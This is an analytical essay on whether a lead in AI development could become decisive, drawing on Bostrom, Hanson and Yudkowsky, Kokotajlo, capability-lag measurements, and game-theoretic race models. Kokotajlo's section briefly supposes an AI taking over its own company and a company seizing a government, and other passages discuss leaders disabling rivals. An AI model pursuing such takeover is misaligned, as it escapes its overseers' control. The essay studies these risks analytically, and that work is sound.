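The 36 months in the row for the fusion bomb appear to run to November 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a full two-stage weapon. The row apparently leaves out the Soviet test of 1953 because that bomb drew only part of its energy from fusion. Even in these well-documented cases, the length of a lead depends on what counts as catching up.

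A takeoff of three weeks would fit inside all six gaps, but a takeoff of a year would fit inside only three. The gaps in AI may also be shorter, because only two countries were competing for most of these firsts. With a dozen serious developers, the leader and the runner-up are likely to be closer together. Bostrom thought that mathematical discoveries might be a better parallel, since they need no new factories. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key encryption by the early 1970s, but academics who were unaware of this work rediscovered and published them only in 1976 and 1978.

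Whether a lead is decisive depends more on the capability gap at the end of takeoff than on the gap at the start. Bostrom compares two projects to cyclists climbing a hill, one a little behind the other. When the leader reaches the top and starts down the other side, the distance between them grows quickly. In his worked example, takeoff takes twelve months and the leader is six months ahead. A project takes nine months to reach the crossover point, after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader gets there, the rival is still three months short of crossover. Bostrom thinks this would let the leader disable its competitors, even though takeoff is not especially fast and the two projects' takeoffs overlap.

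Grace argues that before crossover, most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, so others are presumably improving about as fast. But Bostrom says an AI-run project might be unusually good at keeping its discoveries secret, because it would have no disgruntled employees whom a rival could bribe or hire.

### Levels and gaps

The level view and the gap view differ on how large the leader's superiority would have to be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. On the level view, which advocates of racing seem to assume, there is some level N at which an AI dominates everyone with weaker AI, including a rival at level N − 1. On the gap view, no single step is enough, and a party dominates only when it is far ahead, for example at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15.

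On the gap view, the AI race can end only when one project gets far enough ahead of its rivals, so there is no fixed level to race to. A project at level 30 has won if its rival is at 15, but not if its rival is at 29. Many amateur baseball leagues have a mercy rule that works the same way, ending the game early once one team leads by, say, ten runs, however many it has scored.

Only the level view gives the race a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a race needs a clear goal, which is why nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product, and they accept a decisive advantage as such a goal. But on the gap view, the goal moves whenever the rival advances. On the level view, second place is worthless even if the runner-up is only days behind, provided the winner acts in time. On the gap view, a country that fears domination doesn't have to come first, because it is safe as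 long as it stays close.

Aschenbrenner states the level view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but that with superintelligence "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". That sentence doesn't cover the case where both sides have superintelligence and one side's is better.

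Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it plausible that progress will be too continuous for a single step to be decisive. They cite work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which makes it seem unlikely that a country could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics would hold back a country trying to mass-produce them.

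Still, the level view could be right even if capability grows gradually. An encrypted message is either readable or not, so a slightly better code-breaking machine can reveal the enemy's orders in intercepts that were useless before. If victory depended on one task of this kind, gradual progress could produce a sudden winner. For the level view to hold, there must be a task that decides the whole contest and that the rival cannot soon match or counter. The obvious candidate is destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them.

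In the Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander distinguishes the two kinds of technology by asking whether a slightly worse version can exist. He considers nuclear weapons binary, because no slightly worse bomb destroys half a city and a country without them has only ordinary explosives. Stealth bombers are graded, because when the United States built them, its rivals still had less stealthy planes. Alexander groups AI with the bombers, since a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI, not none. The one exception he allows is a takeoff in which AI improves itself without limit once it passes some threshold. A country six months behind could then discover that its rival had gained fusion power and starships overnight.

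The test helps identify thresholds, but it is a poor guide to how long a lead lasts. The lead in stealth that Arbel and Tokson mention has lasted far longer than the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Nuclear weapons were also less binary in 1945 than they look now. The United States had only a handful of them, and one night of conventional firebombing in Tokyo that March had caused a death toll similar in scale to that of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima.

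Two readers in Grace's discussion disagreed about whether this early monopoly was a decisive advantage. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. The other replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. If the second reader is right, even a binary weapon gives dominance only to a country that has enough of it, which is the gap view in another form.

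Coming first might then bring a smaller advantage. Mateusz describes an America that would be sure to win a war against China and its partners, but only with heavy losses, or one that could bargain harder than before but would still have to compromise. Advocates of racing mostly advise securing an advantage without explaining how a government should use one of this size.

### What a three-month lead is worth

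Whether a wide gap can open depends partly on the shape of the growth curve. If two projects follow the same curve three months apart, and capability doubles every four months, the leader is always 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable as its rival. The absolute difference between them keeps growing.

Explosive growth is different. In the case k = 2 of the growth law, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite, at a moment t*. The rival always has three months more to go than the leader, so the ratio between them is

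leader / rival = 1 + lag / (t* − t)

With twelve months left, the leader is only 1.25 times ahead, less than in the exponential case, so a government that measured the gap then would see no cause for alarm. The leader is 4 times ahead with one month left and 31 times ahead with a tenth of a month, or about three days, left.

If k is 0.5, capability grows as the square of the time since the curve started from zero. After one year, the leader is 12²/9², or about 1.8, times as capable as a rival three months behind. After five years the ratio is 60²/57², or about 1.1, and it keeps falling towards 1. The lead would eventually give almost no relative advantage, even though the leader stayed three months ahead.

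Real growth would level off somewhere. With k = 2, a ceiling of 1,000 and one unit of time equal to a year, as in the earlier example of capped growth, the leader reaches 990 when its rival is at about 4, making it almost 240 times as capable. Three months later the rival reaches 990 too. The leader is at least ten times as capable for about twelve weeks, and soon afterwards the two are nearly equal. To win, the leader would have to stop its rival during those weeks.

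A lead in AI capability does not give a project an equal lead in power. A project whose AI is 31 times as good at research does not have 31 times as many ships, soldiers or power stations. It may have better designs, but somebody still has to build them. A ratio of 1.25 might be enough to win in code-breaking, while a ratio of 31 in research might come too late to help in a war of attrition. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, a far longer lead than any in Bostrom's table, and gained a luxury trade from it.

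Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a short dissent that Grace published with her summary that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this conceivable but unlikely. Budgets have grown since 2014, and by the same calculation a project that spends a hundred billion dollars a year would need only a hundredfold increase. Christiano also expected most inventors to sell or lease their technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. Grace added that if a company sold its AI to everyone, the copies together might be more capable than all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, since they would be working for different owners.

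### Whether a slow takeoff could still produce a winner

Christiano expects AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster, with progress spread across many projects. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, accepted that picture but argued that there was still at least a 30 percent chance that one project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world. Kokotajlo did not assume that it would do so, since a project with an obedient AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI.

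He argues from military history, using the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means winning about nine games in ten. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation was at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down thirty-year-old fighters until it ran out of ammunition. If history now runs ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be worth as much as a thirty-year lead was then.

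Kokotajlo argues that a project could get that far ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else put together. In his model, each project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets has the most to build on, so its lead over the next project grows, even though the others together discover more. He expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions will still be much the same. The leader could also fund itself with investors' money for years instead of selling its inventions. He thinks a single laboratory leaks far less than a whole economy, such as Britain's, which tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret.

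The comparison with thirty years of history has two weak points. First, Kokotajlo imagines the lead narrowing to six months and says that this would be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At ten to a hundred times the old pace, six months would be like 5 to 50 years, unless progress had become even faster by then, and five years is well short of thirty. Second, the nations in his comparison had the factories and fleets of their own time, while an AI project might have only the knowledge. A shipyard that obtained the plans of the British battleship *Dreadnought* in 1876, thirty years before its launch, could not have built it, because nobody had yet invented the steam turbines that drove it.

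Rivals might also form a coalition, pool their discoveries and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo replies that this would be harder than a trade embargo, since AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would be another project that could gain the advantage itself. That may be true, but power shared among many governments would be very different from power held by one company.

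Kokotajlo later found a more serious flaw. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he explains that he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. If the leader has 90 discoveries its rival lacks, and the rival can make or pick up 30 a year, the rival needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If everyone becomes ten times faster, the rival needs less than four months, even though the lead is still 90 discoveries. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 secret discoveries.

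He illustrates this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. The same happens with two projects if each relies entirely on its own discoveries. If nine tenths of the discoveries the leader uses are public, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks fast. The calculation with a three-month lag also holds only if there is no such wind. If the lag shrank in step with the time left, from three months with a year to go to about a week with a month to go, the leader would stay only 1.25 times ahead until the very end.

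One reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in discoveries rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be the better measure. If it is, the leader gets stronger as its lead in discoveries grows, even if its lead in time does not. Another reader argued that hoarding discoveries gets easier if research speeds up and spying does not. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic loss of lead time.

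Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely a takeoff is spread, the less likely a decisive advantage becomes. But a takeoff need not be spread widely. He thought it would probably be enough for one company to do 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano accepted that a major nation might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery", not going to war with the United States. In most of the cases he imagined, the company's own AI would already have taken over the company.

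## How leads are kept, lost and exchanged

Kokotajlo's revised argument depends on how much of a leader's knowledge reaches its rivals. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008, in a series of blog posts on whether one small project could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a very fast takeoff.

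### One project against the world

Hanson began by imagining UberTool, a company whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. It sells almost nothing and uses each improved tool to improve the rest. It stays hidden until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding a few years later, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved the project. He argued that useful tools also need thousands of small insights. These usually come from a large community of builders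 and users, so a project that isolates itself loses their help.

Hanson argued that the winner's margin grows when past wins make the next win easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when competitors can learn about each other's work, follow shared standards or buy parts from one another. His example of a huge margin is life on Earth, because our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other. Farming and industry spread more evenly, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. He therefore expected the next jump in growth to be worldwide, not confined to one project.

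Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list but gave most weight to the advantage that builds on itself. Each machine in Good's intelligence explosion is better at inventing than the one before, whereas Engelbart's mouse did not make Engelbart's brain any better at inventing.

He also explained why the gains would stay with the project that made them. If two AIs each form their own concept of an apple when they first see one, whatever they later learn about apples is, in effect, written in two different languages. Trading improvements to their programs would be harder still, because an AI can change its own code far more easily than it can adapt the change for an AI built differently. In 2008 nobody could buy ready-made knowledge to add to a new AI program, so each program had to learn from raw examples.

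Hanson answered that most new technologies start in many incompatible styles and then settle on one, as cars did after early experiments with steam. Once there is a standard, competitors can share improvements, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat them. He dismissed as fantasy the idea that raw data and the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence, arguing that an AI would have to inherit much of what people already knew.

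He was also unimpressed by equations that show explosive growth. He wrote that new ventures almost always have a coherent story in which their profits soar, but very few million-dollar investments ever return billions. Yudkowsky pointed out that the story is sometimes true, as it was for Microsoft and Google.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Nearly all leading language models now use versions of one design, the transformer, and learn from much the same public text, as Hanson's account of standards would suggest. But they get far on raw data and a mathematical design, which supports Yudkowsky's view, although the data is a huge stock of human knowledge. Yudkowsky was also right to doubt that AI would consist of many narrow specialists trading skills, since a single model now writes code, translates and answers legal questions. His apple argument has held up less well, because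 although two models may store their concepts in incompatible ways, both can read and write English, so one can learn from what the other writes.

### How followers catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to read what others publish. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, but it kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published both its method and its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. After that, OpenAI's secrecy no longer mattered much, because an idea stays exclusive only until a competitor willing to publish it works it out.

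Staff who change jobs take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. But The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent. This could help either the United States or its rivals, since American laboratories gain fewer people but also train fewer who might later take their methods home.

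A follower can also learn from the leader's product through distillation. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, records the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to give similar answers. It does not need to know how the leader produced the ability it is copying. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models.

Distillation can copy only the abilities that show up in the leading model's answers. The technology site The Decoder suggests this may be why Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, is so far behind American models at writing cyberattacks. The public versions of the American models have safeguards against such requests, and a copyist can learn very little from a refusal. If this explanation is right, safeguards meant to stop criminals also make it harder for rivals to catch up.

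Stealing a leading developer's weights would close the gap immediately. The thief would have the finished model without paying to train it, though running it would still take many chips. But the weights don't include the methods, data and experience needed to build the next model, so the gap would probably open again. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and this legally narrows the gap for everyone behind them.

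Finally, a developer can spend less when another has already found an approach that works. If ten approaches looked promising and only one worked, a follower who knows which one can skip the other nine. Better chips and algorithms also make it cheaper each year to reach any given level of capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 tests into a single score, its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released eight and a half months later, scored 149.7. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computation in training, although Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

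A follower can catch up with the leader by copying, but it can overtake only with something the leader doesn't have. A follower that repeatedly matches the leader a few months late is therefore different from one that takes first place, and the evidence on AI includes both.

### How leaders pull away

Computing power is the most visible advantage. A laboratory with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments at once and serve more customers, whose fees pay for the next chips. The Next Web puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures omit public money, which matters more in China. Yudkowsky noted that many parties can use a good design at once, whereas an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs out of them.

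Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China in order to preserve the American advantage in chips. These controls work slowly, because chips already in use keep working and Chinese firms have more reason to develop their own. The controls would matter much more if AI did most of the research, because a country with ten times the chips could run ten times as many artificial researchers. At present both countries depend on human researchers, and China has many of them.

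AI that speeds up research widens its owner's lead only while rivals lack something as good. If a company sells the model its own engineers use, a competitor's engineers may be using it the day it is released. The advantage comes mainly from the time the company uses the model internally before releasing it.

Suppose a new model doubles the pace of research and its owner keeps it private for three months. The owner does six months' worth of work in that time and gains three months on its rivals. If the model makes research ten times faster, the owner does 30 months' worth and gains 27. Once rivals can use the model too, they need only 2.7 months to do those 27 months of work, which is the correction Kokotajlo had to make. But for those 2.7 months they face an opponent more than two years ahead, measured at the original pace of research. If the owner is using an even better model by then,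 they may never catch up.

Laboratories already keep finished models private for a time before releasing them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months the model could do little to help build its successor. The same delay would help a laboratory far more if its model could do most of a researcher's job.

Secrecy keeps an advance private for longer, but a model that nobody can buy earns nothing. A laboratory that hides its work also gives up the small improvements that outsiders would have contributed, as Hanson would point out. Selective release is a compromise. JPMorganChase writes that Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, could widen differences in capability "overnight". The bank also expects China to develop something comparable, so it doesn't regard the advantage as permanent.

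### What the measurements show

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times", but Epoch's count is of models, not companies. The count rose when OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini and when GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5, although the same company stayed in front. The scores in Epoch's table suggest that OpenAI held first place for half a year, from December 2025 to the end of the count, as its own models replaced one another at the top.

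Some changes of leader are also too small to mean much. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released models, which Epoch scores at 155.9 and 155.6. In June ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place by one point, 161 to 160. Epoch later recalculated the index and put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro back in first place, 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch treats any increase as a change of leader and says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

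Epoch AI finds that American developers made every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and no Chinese model reaches the top of its later table. Epoch measures the gap by taking the best Chinese score on a given day and finding how long ago the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. However, Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as saying that models from the two countries "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, and by March 2026 Anthropic's best model was 2.7 percent ahead. Both accounts may be accurate on their own measures, since different tests can rank close competitors differently.

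Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies cyberattack skills, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best American models in several fields. The table shows their results alongside Epoch's.

| Source and date | What was compared | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models | General index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
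| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | Several fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | General index | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Assembling furniture from photographs | About 7 months |
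| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The rows about open-weight models are useful evidence about China, because GLM and DeepSeek are Chinese, but Chinese models and open-weight models are not the same group. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, for example, has closed weights. It came out on 19 May 2026 and scored 153.2 on Epoch's index, almost the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six months and a day earlier. Six months is therefore a fair estimate of the overall gap between the countries that spring, slightly below CAISI's estimate of eight.

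AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in cyber skills has narrowed. Its newer estimate rests on 70 narrow tasks, and Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) notes that the lag is somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. CAISI, by contrast, reported that China was falling further behind. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda and points out that an independent index from Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap.

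Which model leads depends on the task, as Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the part of a website that users see. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reported that it trailed the best American models in cyberattacks. The two institutes tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did not turn any of them into the most severe kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the victim's machine, while the strongest American models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models.

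The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is with what those models' owners could do rather than what ordinary customers could. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts on a network with no active defenders, so an attacker may not need the best model to break into a badly protected company.

General indexes of AI capability may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argues that the Artificial Analysis index does not fully represent the frontier. It expects open models to stay close in coding, where there is plenty of public material and a computer can check the answers, while the best closed models move on to more valuable tasks.

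A short lag in time can also go with a large gap in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but by then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. Epoch's four-month lag likewise goes with a gap of eight points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The lag in months is the more useful measure for a business waiting for a cheap version of last winter's best model, while the gap in points is more useful to a government worried about what a rival could do to it tomorrow.

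### What would mark the end of the pattern

On the whole, the record up to autumn 2026 favours Hanson, because useful methods spread within months despite an investment advantage of 23 to 1. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and so far people have done, or at least directed, most of that work. Both men could have expected what has happened up to now, and they disagree about what comes next.

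The record also covers only models that people outside the laboratory can test. Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" as unreleased and gives no score for it. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec tells The Cipher Brief that the real gap between American and Chinese models may be smaller than it looks, because outsiders know little about what Chinese companies run in private. Unreleased American models could equally make it larger.

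Tracking the lag over time would help, because a lag grows only when the follower improves more slowly than the leader did at the same level. If the follower needs two months to make an advance that took the leader one, its lag grows by half a month every month. If it stops improving, the lag grows by a full month every month. A steady lag means the follower is improving as fast as the leader did at the same level.

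If growth is explosive, a laboratory that stays the same number of months behind the leader still falls further behind in capability. Observers therefore have to measure both the time lag and the capability gap, preferably with new tests that no laboratory has had a chance to practise on.

Evidence that leads had stopped changing hands would be one company staying ahead by more than the margin of error through several generations of models. Its nearest rival would also have to fall further behind in capability with each generation, without its lag in time shrinking. A long lead alone would not be enough, since GPT-4 led for almost a year before the field caught up. The evidence would be stronger if the leader's own AI were doing most of its research and rivals were still falling behind even though they could copy published methods and older models.

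Public rankings might not reveal a lasting lead. A laboratory far ahead of everyone else could keep its best model for its own research and sell one only slightly better than the competition. It could even let a rival take first place for a few weeks, and the ranking would look just as it did in 2025. To detect the lead, an inspector would need to know when the laboratory finished training its best model, when its researchers began to use it, and how it compared with the best model on sale. If the gap between those two models grew from one generation to the next, the lead would have stopped changing hands, even though the public ranking still showed rivals trading first place.

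## Models of a race with and without a finish line

A ranking shows who is ahead, but the value of a lead depends on whether the race ends and, if so, how.

In a simple model of a race, two laboratories are equally likely to make each new breakthrough, and the first to reach a fixed total wins everything. If the leader needs one more breakthrough and its rival needs two, the leader wins 75 percent of the time, because the rival must make both of the next two breakthroughs, which has a 25 percent chance. With the same lead, but needing ten more to its rival's eleven, the leader wins only 59 percent of the time.

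To get the second figure, imagine that the two carry on until they have made 20 more breakthroughs between them, by which time one of them must have won. The leader wins if it makes at least ten of the 20. They split them ten each 17.6 percent of the time, and the remaining cases favour each side equally often. The leader's chance is therefore 50 percent plus half of 17.6, or 58.8. For a leader that needs n more, it is

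P = 1/2 + C(2n, n) / 2^(2n + 1)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things out of 2n. If n is 100, P is only 53 percent.

A small lead is worth a lot near the finish line and almost nothing far from it. If there is no finish line, the rivals are certain to keep trading the lead forever. The leader can still earn more than its rival while it is ahead, but its lead never decides the race.

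It also matters whether past successes bring a competitor closer to the finish. In early economic models of patent races, such as Glenn Loury's 1979 model, a firm decides once how much to invest and then waits for a discovery that is equally likely every month. A firm that has waited five years is no closer than one that started yesterday, so no firm is ever ahead. If superintelligence depended on one lucky idea, the AI race would be like this, and having the best AI model today would help only if it made the idea easier to find.

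### When rivals react to each other

In the example above, both laboratories keep going regardless of which is ahead, but real firms can speed up, slow down or quit. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) works out when a small lead is enough to end the contest. In its basic model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the research it has already done, and each firm can see what the other is doing. The follower knows that the leader can match its spending and stay ahead. If the prize is too small to repay two firms for racing, the follower drops out at once, however small the leader's head start.

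The race stays competitive if the follower can leapfrog the leader. If research has several stages, the follower may get lucky and complete one first. If secrecy delays what firms learn about each other's efforts, the follower can also speed up and take the lead before the leader reacts. AI research has both features, since it advances in many separate steps and laboratories keep finished models private for months.

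Harris and Vickers studied races in which the laggard gives up. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), two players take turns choosing how far to advance toward a prize, and luck plays no part. Once one player is far enough ahead to have in effect won, the other makes no effort, so the leader can go at the pace it would choose alone. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) adds luck. The leader then tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes.

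A small calculation shows why a laggard might quit. Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100. Each round costs each of them 20 and produces one breakthrough, which either is equally likely to make. If both need one more breakthrough, each has an even chance of winning 100 and pays 20, so its position is worth 30. A laboratory that needs two when its rival needs one would have to pay 20 for an even chance of reaching that level position. That chance is worth only 15, so it quits. The leader is then certain to win, whereas it would have won 75 percent of the time if both had continued. If a round costs only 10, the level position is worth 40 and an even chance of reaching it is worth 20, so the laggard carries on.

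AI laboratories six months behind the leaders are still spending heavily, which under these models suggests they don't think they have lost. They may believe that the prize is enormous compared with the cost, that the finish is far away, or that coming second would still be very profitable.

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers, 2001) models a race with no finish line. Firms in an industry keep innovating one step at a time, and their profits depend on the gap between them. A firm that is behind has to catch up before it can overtake. Firms that are level have the strongest reason to innovate, because getting a step ahead lets them escape fierce competition. A little imitation speeds up growth by bringing firms level more often, but too much slows it down, because an innovation that everyone soon copies is hardly worth making.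 Distillation and open-weight models make imitation easier in AI, so they could affect progress in both ways.

### Adding a disaster to the race for a prize

Unlike these models, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) includes the possibility of a disaster. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance that the AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e (enmity) is how much a team minds a rival's victory.

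With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the result takes a line of algebra. Let the leader be Δ ahead and choose safety level s. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ, which is then also its average payoff. It is content to stay behind as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, with a maximum of 1, without falling behind. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent if e is 1 and 60 percent if e is 0.5. If the teams are level, neither can take any precautions without falling behind, and disaster is certain.

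In this model, the closest race is the most dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close will cut precautions to stay ahead.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied how the length of the race changes behaviour. Two developers need W rounds of work to reach AI supremacy, which brings a prize B. In each round they also earn a smaller benefit b. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. The probability of a setback is p if the developer always cuts corners and proportionately less if it does so only some of the time. The model assumes that developers tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more.

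When the prize B is much larger than the income from each round, two comparisons determine the result. The payoffs here ignore that income. Two safe developers finish in W rounds and split the prize, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times faster but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so each earns an average of s(1 − p)B/(2W) per round. Both developers are better off both being safe than both being unsafe if p > 1 − 1/s.

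Imitation favours safety only at a higher level of risk. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe developer gets nothing and the unsafe one earns s(1 − p)B/W. If a developer is equally likely to meet either type, safe developers earn more on average only if p > 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, developers would all be better off safe if the risk exceeds 33 percent, but the population drifts toward unsafe development unless the risk exceeds 78 percent. Han and colleagues would regulate only between these thresholds. Below 33 percent, in their model, speed is worth the risk even for the group, although they count only the developers' gains and losses.

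A finish line has almost no effect on developers' behaviour if it is far enough away. In one of the paper's examples, the prize is 10,000 and the benefit per round is 4. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 per round, so speed matters most. If it takes a million rounds, the prize averages 0.01 per round, and developers care about steady income instead. At a setback risk of 60 percent, unsafe developers dominate the short race, while safe and conditionally safe developers take over the long one.

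*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure to the static race, in which developers make their choices only once. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, summarizes a main result, that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more developers, more of it goes to speed.

Gan's own model quantifies a race among three laboratories during a takeoff that begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but being first doesn't guarantee it. A laboratory one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time. A catastrophe at any laboratory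 destroys the value of all three.

The heart of the model is the decision whether to accept one more month of delay. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, which lowers the total hazard by some amount V. If all N laboratories slow down together, they get all of V and lose only a month's interest, r. A laboratory that slows down alone gets only V/N, because it makes only its own work safer. It also loses the month's interest and some of its chance of the prize. It therefore accepts the delay only if

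V ≥ N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, a laboratory on its own requires a reduction in hazard of about 8.3 percent a month. Three laboratories acting together would accept the delay for 0.25 percent. The consequences are large:

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
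|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All follow one common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Most of the first row consists of assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be to explain a race that fast, but it cannot prove that laboratories race because of the prize.

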